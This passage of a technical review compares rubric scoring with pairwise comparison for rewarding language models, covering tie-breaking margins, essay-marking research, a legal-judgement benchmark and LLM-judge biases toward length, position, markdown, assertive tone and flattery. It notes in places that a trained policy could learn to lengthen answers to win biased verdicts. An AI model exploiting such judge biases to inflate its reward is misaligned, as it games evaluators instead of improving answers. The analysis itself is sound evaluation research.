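If the grader wrongly marks a failure in one of eight perfect answers, the rewards no longer tie exactly, so ConRub-Med makes no comparison and that answer keeps its large negative advantage. The length penalty can also prevent a tie. If one of eight perfect answers runs to 6,200 tokens, its reward falls by only 0.03, but its advantage is −2.47. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, calls the result of magnifying such small gaps an "illusory advantage".

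Comparison could be extended to near ties by comparing responses whenever their scores fall within some margin. If the margin is too narrow, score differences caused by misread criteria will still decide many groups. If it is too wide, the judge can choose a response for its style even though it really failed a criterion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that near ties would require a calibrated margin.

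*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a formula that could serve as a starting point. If errors on different criteria are independent, average zero and have the same variance τ², then

variance of the score = τ² / M, where M = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the bicarbonate rubric, M is 529/89, or 5.9, so its seven unequal criteria average out noise about as well as six equal ones. With an error rate of 1.6% per verdict, the standard deviation is about 0.05 for one score and 0.07 for the difference between two. A margin of two standard deviations would be about 0.15, or 3.4 of the 23 points. Misusing the patient's blood values loses 3 points, which is within that margin, so the judge could prefer an answer that made this mistake to one that met every criterion.

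The formula is only a rough guide, because errors on a perfect answer can only lower its score and so don't average zero. Developers can measure the noise directly by grading the same responses several times. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) regraded ten solutions ten times each and found 98.3% agreement between verdicts. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) graded 400 code changes five times each, then counted the criteria with mixed verdicts and the tasks whose four code changes kept the same order all five times. The second count is more useful for setting a margin, since training depends on the order.

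One margin may not suit every prompt. Landesberg tested which signals predict how much a better judge would improve the choice among four responses. The correlation with that improvement was 0.26 for the spread over five regradings and 0.01 for the gap between the top two scores, but the gap could hardly predict anything because it was zero on 99% of prompts. Averaging five gradings cut ties at the top to 29% of prompts but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation, regrading only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Developers could therefore regrade close responses first and compare only those that remain close.

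Applying a margin to individual pairs can also produce contradictory rankings. If the margin is 0.15 and three responses score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, the rubric ranks the first above the third, but the judge may prefer the third to the second and the second to the first. Applying the margin to the whole group, as Wang and colleagues do when they drop groups, avoids this. The judge would compare responses only if all eight scores were within the margin of one another, and rubric scores would determine the ranking in every other group.

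## Whether experts see by comparison what rubrics miss

Breaking ties by comparison makes sense only if judges comparing two good responses can notice differences in quality that the criteria leave out. Examination boards have argued about a similar idea for years, mostly over school essays. A more direct test came recently, when 51 lawyers scored and compared legal work written by a language model.

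### The older claim about comparing essays

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing two things than at assigning a value to one. Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, applied this idea to examinations. Comparative judgement is pairwise grading by overall impression, and a Bradley-Terry model usually turns the examiners' choices into scores. In the adaptive version, software uses earlier results to pair works of similar quality. Pollitt claims that this version is extremely reliable. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. By this estimate, almost all of the spread in scores reflected real differences between the essays rather than chance.

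Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing inflates this statistic, which can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random. This is probably because an essay that wins early by luck is then paired with other early winners. It has few chances to lose to essays near the bottom, so its lucky streak is counted as a real difference.

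Real essays show the same inflation. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays, but 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of them. A separate study without adaptive pairing gave 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. In *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, Kimbell (2022) calls the method a game-changing innovation but accepts that Bramley found a problem in the adaptive part. Seeded and Swiss tournaments also choose pairs from earlier results, so the same caution applies if a developer judges them by how consistent their rankings look.

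A reliability of 0.70 is still respectable for essays, so the dispute doesn't settle why comparison works. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether putting two essays side by side matters. They had 150 essays by English pupils, each marked out of 40 by the same 17 examiners. For every real comparison in an earlier study, they looked up which of the two essays one of these examiners had marked higher, and picked an essay at random if the marks were equal. Scores built from these artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other English results about as well as scores from the real ones. The judges in the real comparisons had experience of marking this paper, unlike the 17 examiners, so the test probably favoured real comparison.

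Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgement succeeds because each essay is judged many times, about 13 on average, and because of the statistics that combine those judgements. Comparing and marking may also overlap in practice. According to an *Editorial* (2022) in the journal *Research Matters*, some judges can compare two scripts only by marking both, even when told not to.

However, a mark out of 40 separates most pairs of essays. If every essay had received full marks, the artificial comparisons would all have been decided at random. The result therefore shows that good absolute marks can replace comparisons, but it doesn't cover the case where every essay gets full marks.

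### Thirty legal tasks, scored and compared

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers at Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey tested both methods on 30 commercial law tasks. One task is to write counter-arguments to a brief, and another is to write a contract clause that favours the client more. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and some criteria deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

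Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the responses. Its instructions named six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. For each response, the researchers set all six to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate", and they measured how often each method recovered this order. Neither method defines quality in this test, but the test depends on the instructions having produced real differences. When GPT-5.4 compared the responses as a check, it preferred the excellent response to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. Other ways of varying quality gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted a harder test.

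The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one response at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. They alternated between methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The higher-quality response won 66.9% of the comparisons. It won 54.2% when the researchers chose the winner by rubric score and counted ties as half a win. The difference is 12.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6. Guessing would give 50%, so comparison beat chance by about four times as much as rubric scoring did.

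Comparison was also faster, with a median time of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for a rubric score, even though a comparison involves two responses. Some of the saving may have come from skimming. The reported differences in length imply that a typical set of three responses ran to roughly 4,000 words. Getting through the set in three comparisons at the median time would mean reading about 700 words a minute, against about 280 for three rubric scores. Benton and Gallacher say a good reader typically reads about 300 words a minute on a screen. The lawyers recovered the intended order in 70.8% of the slower comparisons and 64.9% of the faster ones.

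### Why pooling makes the gap look larger

The headline result of *JudgmentBench* is a much bigger difference. The rank correlation with the intended order of quality, averaged over the 30 tasks, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. To get an order for each task, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements. For comparisons they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to get one strength per quality level, and for rubrics they averaged the scores at each level. The correlation is 1 if all three levels are in the right order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

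Combining judgements cancels random errors, so individual verdicts that only modestly favour the better level produce a nearly perfect ranking. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of choosing the better level, a majority of 17 will choose it about 93% of the time.

Averaging also removes random errors from rubric scores, but the average converges on the order the rubric implies. If the criteria give no more credit to an excellent response than to a good one, adding more lawyers won't distinguish them. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the pooled judgements put two levels in the right order.

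| Judge and method | Good over intermediate | Excellent over good | Excellent over intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, comparisons | 93 | 83 | 97 |
| Lawyers, rubric | 60 | 53 | 57 |
| Lawyers, rubric without deductions | 63 | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4, comparisons | 87 | 57 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 50 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, rubric without deductions | 73 | 57 | 83 |

With only 30 tasks, none of the lawyers' three pooled rubric results is clearly different from chance.

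The rank correlation matters for a benchmark that can collect many expert opinions on each task. For training, the win rate is usually the better guide, because one model judges each pair only once or twice, and more calls to the same model would repeat its biases.

### How far the lawyers agreed

A lawyer's choice of quality level matched the majority choice of the other lawyers on the same task in 66.2% of cases, but any two lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. Independent judges who each chose the better level 66.9% of the time would agree at almost the same rate, 55.7% (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). The lawyers therefore showed little sign of a shared professional taste beyond their general lean towards the better level.

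This may understate their agreement, because the lawyers mostly saw different responses. The researchers generated 50 versions of each task at each level, and two lawyers judged the same pair only three times. Rubric scores overlapped 206 times, with a reliability of 0.442, which the paper calls moderate. The two methods' agreement figures measure different things, so they don't show which method was more consistent.

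The results by experience also raise doubts about hidden expertise as the explanation. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice chose the higher-quality response in 74.3% of comparisons, against 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The most senior lawyers also gained the least from comparison, which beat rubric scoring by 5.0 points for them and by 18.7 for the less experienced group. They should have gained the most if comparison worked mainly by drawing on knowledge that experts can't put into words. But senior lawyers may have had a different idea of good work from the one in the instructions, in which case it would not be a mistake for them to rank the responses differently than intended.

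### Model judges

The researchers repeated the test with eight model judges, and all eight recovered the order more often by comparing than by scoring. The table gives win rates in per cent for five of the judges.

| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
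| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0 | 53.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than the lawyers, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge of legal work. In 99.3% of the lawyers' pairs, the higher-quality response was the longer one, so a program that always picked the longer response would have beaten every judge in the table. Since model judges often favour length, their high win rates are hard to interpret. Opus 4.8 also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the responses, and may recognise what that family produces when asked for excellent work.

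Most of the models' rubric win rates are below 50%. GPT-5.4's is low because it deducted more points on average from the excellent responses than from the intermediate ones (3.0 against 1.9). This outweighed the additional positive points it gave the excellent responses (10.3 against 9.4), so their net score was slightly lower. The deductions may have been larger because longer responses contain more statements that a judge can find fault with.

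Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores ordered the levels correctly on an average of 71% of tasks, the same as its comparisons. Changing the scoring rule therefore closed GPT-5.4's whole gap in the pooled results. The change isn't necessarily an improvement, because a rubric without deductions rewards a response for covering more ground and ignores its errors. The lawyers' rubric results hardly changed without deductions, so their gap must have another cause.

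### Low resolution without a ceiling

The lawyers' rubric scores were spread widely across the available range, so the responses were not tying at full marks. The rubrics failed instead because their totals mostly did not vary with the intended quality.

The verdicts on single criteria show why. When the researchers compared an excellent and an intermediate response on the same criterion, the two received equal points 75.4% of the time. The excellent response got more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%, so it came out ahead in only 57% of the cases where the scores differed. The ties include cases in which both responses failed the criterion, not just those in which both passed.

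The rubrics may have measured something else. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 80% corresponded to one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A response that covers the required points can pass these criteria whether its reasoning is deep or shallow. This resembles an all-pass tie on a single criterion and supports the idea that comparison can detect differences in degree, though criteria written for depth and nuance might have detected them too.

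A direct test would have experts compare only responses that had already received full marks. *JudgmentBench* can't easily supply one, because no lawyer both scored and compared responses to the same task. The quality differences were also artificial, since all six qualities rose or fell together. To check this, the researchers generated responses that were strong in some qualities and weaker in others, and had GPT-5.4, rather than lawyers, judge 1,500 pairs. It recovered the intended order 58% of the time by comparison and 45% by rubric, much the same gap as before.

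### Reversing which response is longer

Because length and quality rose together, the lawyers could have been choosing the longer response. The size of the difference in length had little effect, since they preferred the better response in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of those with the largest. But they might still have favored the longer response regardless of how much longer it was.

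In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, after the researchers had replaced the lower-quality response with a longer one of the same nominal quality. If the excellent response had 1,800 words and the other had 1,000, the researchers set a target of 2,600 words for the replacement, so that it would be 800 words longer than the excellent response instead of 800 words shorter. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent response in 70.3% of these pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% after the replacement.

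To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers used a simple model:

share preferring the excellent response before = 0.5 + Q + L

share preferring the excellent response after = 0.5 + Q − L

Here L is the advantage that goes with being longer and Q is everything else. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2, or about 0.133, which leaves 0.070 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. Under the model, the excellent response would have won 57.0% of the time if the two had been equally long. The 95% confidence interval for length's share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

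The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the other response changes only its length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model that has to write 2,600 words instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis or padding. If the extra analysis alone took 5 percentage points from the excellent response, length's share would fall to about 53%. If padding instead made the new version worse and gave the excellent response 5 more points, the share would rise to about 78%.

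The researchers reply that length and quality may be inseparable in legal work, because careful lawyers need space to deal with exceptions, follow the details and reason through ambiguities. A preference for longer responses would then be partly a preference for better ones. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the main result. If the lengthened responses were better, the labels "excellent" and "intermediate" no longer give the correct order, and if they weren't, the lawyers were rewarding length. Either way, the original win rate overstates how well comparison detects quality apart from length.

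The same may be true of the rubric's smaller advantage, since a longer response can satisfy more criteria. The follow-up collected only comparisons, so it doesn't show how the rubric scores would have changed. The implied 57.0% win rate at equal length therefore isn't directly comparable with the rubric's 54.2%.

Examiners' comparisons don't always depend more on length than their marks do. In Benton and Gallacher's study, length was related to score in a very similar way under both methods. Very short essays did badly, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. The judges were experienced markers of the examination, and pupils' essays vary in length for many reasons besides an instruction to write well.

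### Comparison against a simpler mark scheme

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, also had the same experts compare and score. Fifteen examiners of English essays used a deliberately simple scoring method called "levels-only" marking. An examiner picks a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and a level from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, without deciding on a precise mark within each level. Each method had its own set of 150 essays, matched by the marks they had received in the real examination.

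The last column of the table shows how well the scores predicted the pupils' marks on a similar essay in another paper.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking | 1 | 149 | – | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
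| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A comparison took 3.65 minutes and a levels-only mark took 3.13, so comparing was no faster here. Comparisons needed about twice as many hours as three levels-only marks to predict the other essay equally well. The difference in time is clearer than any difference in reliability or prediction, because the two methods' reliability figures come from different formulas and the differences in prediction were not statistically significant. The lawyers may have saved time in large part because their rubrics took so long to apply. A developer who can collect several expert opinions per response may do better with short graded scales than with comparisons.

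This holds for essays of widely varying quality. Levels-only marking allows just 11 totals, so strong essays would often tie under a single examiner, and averaging three examiners' marks would separate only some of them.

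## Which preference biases return when the rubric no longer decides

The lawyers mostly preferred the excellent legal answers until the weaker ones became longer. Model judges have similar biases and may favour a response because it is longer, more heavily formatted, more confident in tone or shown first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described two of these, position bias and verbosity bias. Such biases matter little when one response meets a criterion that the other misses, but they can decide the verdict when both responses meet every criterion.

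### A constant bias and a shrinking quality gap

Adding one term to the Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Let q be the quality gap between two responses, and let b be the judge's pull towards the longer one. If the better response is the shorter one, the pull works against it:

P(judge picks the better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q − b)))

If the better response is the longer one, q + b takes the place of q − b.

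If the judge has a pull of 0.5 toward longer responses and the better response is shorter, the judge is right 82% of the time when the quality gap is 2. If the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the pull stays the same, the judge is right 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The table extends the calculation, assuming that the better response is the longer one in half of all pairs.

| Quality gap | Correct when the better response is shorter | Correct when it is longer | Correct overall | Longer response wins |
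|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 87% | 55% |
| 1 | 62% | 82% | 72% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 67% | 55% | 62% |
| 0 | – | – | – | 62% |

At a gap of 0.2, an unbiased judge would also be right only 55% of the time, so checking overall accuracy would not reveal the bias. But the longer response wins 62% of the time, so length predicts the verdict better than quality does. A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to lengthen its answers faster than it learned to improve them.

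Using comparison only to break ties means that more of the compared pairs are close in quality, because the rubric has already settled many of the pairs with large gaps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. The model predicts this even if the pull stays constant. The pull might also grow, since *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) concluded that extraneous information is more likely to disrupt the evaluation of strong answers.

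### Distractors in answers that follow every instruction

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) built pairs that closely resemble an all-pass tie. They adapted 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three instructions, which a program could check. It then rewrote them to add a distractor, a feature unrelated to the instructions. The distractors were an assertive tone, wordy and complex language, and flattery. Four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judged how well the answers followed the formatting instructions.

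The two versions of an answer deserved the same verdict. Between 85% and 93% of the pairs tied when the judges scored each version separately on a scale of 1 to 7, but only 2% to 7% tied when the judges compared the versions. The larger judges leaned most towards the assertive version, while the smaller ones often preferred the wordy one. This happened even though the prompt allowed ties and told the judge to ignore length, and Tripathi and colleagues combined the results from both presentation orders.

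Part of the contrast comes from coarse scores. A judge that slightly prefers the assertive version may still give both versions a 7. The paper weights the scores by the judge's probabilities, which would almost never produce exact ties, so the scores were presumably rounded before the ties were counted. Pointwise grading may therefore have the same bias, hidden by the coarse scores. If so, schemes that use the judge's probabilities to separate tied responses, as Rubric-ARROW does, could bring the bias back.

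A second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots. The judges chose between two answers, then chose again after OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer to add a distractor. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judges scored the answers separately. Although o3-mini was told to change only the tone, it may also have made the older models' answers clearer. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, so it doesn't show how many of the flips came from the distractor.

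The third experiment varied the quality gap by comparing an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Pairwise and pointwise grading both usually found the better answer when the worse one was not made more assertive. When it was, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy stayed about the same. The choice model predicts this pattern if assertiveness has a constant pull. The result also supports ConRub-Med's decision to let the rubric score settle a pair before any comparison, because the judges missed failures in comparisons that they could recognise in a single answer.

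Comparison can also reveal preferences that may be legitimate. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested judges of spoken answers. Answers with richer content had no consistent advantage when scored separately, but when answers were compared in pairs, the richer one won between 57% and 85% of the time. Richer content may well make an answer better, whereas an assertive tone doesn't make it follow formatting instructions. Comparison makes the judge more sensitive to both kinds of difference.

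### Winners among answers with nearly equal scores

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied pairs of good answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and scored each answer 50 times. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

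The judges still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the same judge's most common verdict on that pair. The rate was above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

However, some of the stable verdicts may reflect real differences, because the scores don't prove that the answers were equally good. The paper's test compares the two models' scores across all the questions, so a lead for one model on some questions cancels a lead for the other elsewhere. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so with 50 scores per answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points. The measured gaps were two to four times as large.

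The evidence for position bias is also weaker than it looks. "Response A" won most of the comparisons on 21 of the 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. The paper treats this as a preference for the first position, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote response A. On eight questions GPT-4o-mini's verdict never changed, even though the order was random, so the paper probably counted wins by answer rather than by position. GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own answers, which Yagubyan accepts as a possible partial explanation, or those answers may have been better.

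One result looks like an order effect. When GPT-4.1-mini judged one question repeatedly with random sampling switched off, its most common verdict still made up only half of the total. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to technical causes, but verdicts that depended entirely on a random response order would also split about evenly.

### Position, length and formatting in newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, in both orders. A judge without position bias would choose the first response half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of that, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.8 points away and GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away. The small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away but gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not have exposed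 its bias.

Results on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and found 908 comparisons in which its verdict changed with the order. In 794 (87%), it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, and its preference for the second summary was much weaker. Summaries of one article may be closer in quality than answers from different chatbots, but the two studies' prompts probably also differed.

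Norman and colleagues report that length has almost no effect. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used pairs with matched content and reached a different conclusion about five of the same models. For each of 50 questions, one pair compared a short answer with a version about 2.8 times as long, which added detail but no new facts. Another pair compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings and bullet points.

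The table compares the two studies. The last two columns give the share of verdicts favoring the longer or formatted version minus the share favoring the other version, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Distance from an even split by position, all pairs | Correlation with length, all pairs | Preference for longer version, matched content | Preference for markdown, matched content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
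| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges showed almost no length effect across all MT-Bench pairs but clearly preferred the padded version when the content matched. Larger quality gaps can explain only part of this difference, because in the choice model the longer response still wins 55% of the time at a gap of 2. Even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length if fuller answers are sometimes better, so correlations this close to zero for every judge are surprising and need an independent check.

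Soumik's figures imply strong pulls in the choice model. A preference of +0.40 means that the longer version won at least 70% of the comparisons that had a winner, a pull of at least 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown implies a pull of about 2, enough to cancel the large quality gap in the first example. The effect may be smaller within a training group, because responses from one policy usually differ less in length and formatting than these pairs did.

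Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be reasonable. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Four of the five judges chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two annotators are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap between their rate and those of the four judges is large.

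*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, also found length bias. It collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of its twelve judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the longer response more often than the human annotators did. Judges also tended to favour responses from their own model family. That bias matters when comparing models but should have little effect within a GRPO group, where all the responses come from the same policy.

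### Position bias inside rubric grading

Rubric grading also has position biases, even when the judge sees only one response. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models choose a score from 1 to 5, with a written description of each score. They varied the order of the five options so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and Gemma-3-27B picked the last one 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B picked each position close to 20% of the time.

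Position bias remained even when the scale had only two options. The most biased judge picked its favoured position roughly 59% of the time on average, a figure calculated from the paper's measure of bias. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.8.

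These shifts can change which response ranks first. Xu and colleagues graded four responses per prompt twice, once averaging the scores over ten option orders and once over ten readings in a single order. The top response differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ties probably explain some of these differences. Repeated readings in one order mostly give the same whole-number score, so several responses may tie for first. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that separate them.

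Position bias still does less direct harm here than in a comparison. The grader can score every response in a group with the same options in the same order. If the order raises every score by the same amount, GRPO's advantages don't change. In a comparison, the two responses always occupy different positions, so any preference for one position favors the response in it.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Giving it a worked example at each end of the scale reduced the measured bias by about a third. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human scores, and averaging over three achieved 70% of that improvement. Repeating the same order ten times achieved only 8%.

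### What each remedy leaves

ConRub-Med and OpenRS guard against position bias by accepting a winner only if it wins in both orders. Suppose the judge has a pull p towards the first position and the two calls err independently. Let d be the combined effect of quality and length in favour of the better response. The odds that this response wins both calls rather than losing both are

e^(d + p) × e^(d − p) = e^(2d)

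The position bias cancels exactly, however strong it is. A stronger bias only makes the two verdicts disagree more often, so fewer pairs get a winner. But d doubles, and so does any length bias.

In the earlier example, the quality gap was 0.2 and a length bias of 0.5 worked against the better response, so d is −0.3. One call picks the better response 43% of the time. Among pairs with agreeing verdicts, that falls to 35%. With a quality gap of 2 and the same length bias, requiring agreement raises accuracy from 82% to 95%. These percentages are calculated, not measured in an experiment. Requiring agreement therefore amplifies the effect of whichever is larger, the quality gap or the length bias.

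Real calls don't err independently, because the same model reads the same two responses. If the judge had no position bias and both calls always made the same mistakes, accuracy would stay at 43%. The true accuracy for such a pair would probably lie between 35% and 43%. But a strong length bias isn't inevitable, since the accepted verdicts in ConRub-Med split evenly between longer and shorter responses.

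Soumik's results show why pairs must be judged in both orders, even by judges that seem unbiased. The five judges' position bias was at most 0.04 when the two responses were identical, but identical responses are easy to recognise as a tie. On 400 real MT-Bench pairs, four of the judges declared ties only 3% or 4% of the time in a single order. Counting disagreement between the two orders as a tie raised their tie rates to between 13% and 21%.

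Asking in both orders also discards some correct verdicts. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, this lowered the judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. The benchmark counts a tie on these pairs as an error, but in training a tie only means the pair provides no signal, so the loss matters less.

Allowing ties helps only if the judge uses the option, which the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study rarely did. It may also leave the remaining verdicts as biased as before. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, averages the verdicts from both orders and ranks models with the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. This model adds ties to the Bradley-Terry formula without changing the odds between the two responses when there is a winner. Under it, an accuracy of 43% without ties would still be 43% on the smaller set of pairs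 that have a winner.

Matching the lengths of the responses removes the length bias and raises accuracy in the example from 43% to 55%. But shortening the better response to match the worse one could remove what made it better. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version between 88% and 100% of the time. Formatting is easier to equalise because a program can strip headings and bullet points without removing content, and Soumik recommends doing this before judging.

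A developer could also measure the judge's length bias on pairs of known equal quality and subtract it from the judge's log-odds that the longer response is better. If the longer response wins 62% of the equal-quality pairs, the bias is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. But this requires a judge that reports probabilities, and the correction would be wrong if the bias were different on the training responses.

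Comparing one criterion at a time doesn't necessarily help. Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate calls for each criterion made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts. When the judges also explained their reasons, separate calls reduced every judge's agreement with human annotators. These results measure overall agreement, not length bias. If the same bias affects every criterion, adding up the verdicts won't cancel it. Even if the verdicts were independent, seven that are each right 43% of the time would produce a correct majority only 34% of the time.

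The same arithmetic applies to a panel of judges that all favour length. With five independent judges, accuracy would fall from 43% to 36%. A panel helps more if its members have opposite biases, as Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B did in Soumik's length test. The gains may still be small. In *PRIMEAPE*, a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 for agreement with humans, while the best single judge scored 49.4. Repeating one judge can't replace a varied panel, because repeats stabilise the verdict without removing the judge's bias. Yagubyan found that 11 repeats were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time.

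### Whether showing the judge a rubric restrains it

Soumik also tested whether a rubric in the prompt makes comparisons fairer. The judge scored both responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gave a separate verdict. On MT-Bench, the rubric alone changed agreement with human verdicts by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

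The published figures on length bias cover the rubric only together with step-by-step reasoning and both presentation orders. The table shows the preference for the padded version.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
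| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Average | +0.18 | +0.30 | +0.33 |

The average preference for length nearly doubled under the combined method, and most of the increase came with step-by-step reasoning. Each figure comes from only 50 pairs, so the changes for individual judges are uncertain, but there is no sign in the table that the rubric restrained length bias. This rubric may even have encouraged it, since a longer answer can look more complete and better reasoned. The preference for markdown hardly changed under the combined method, going from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.60 and 0.49, respectively.

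A rubric with specific requirements might restrain the judge more than these general qualities. A padded answer earns no extra credit under "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours", but it might under "completeness". However, the formatting instructions in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments were just as specific, and judges comparing two answers that followed every instruction still favoured assertive, wordy and flattering ones. These features swayed the judges much less when they scored one answer at a time. A rubric therefore seems to restrain these biases mainly when separate scores decide the outcome, and much less when it only appears in the prompt for a comparison.

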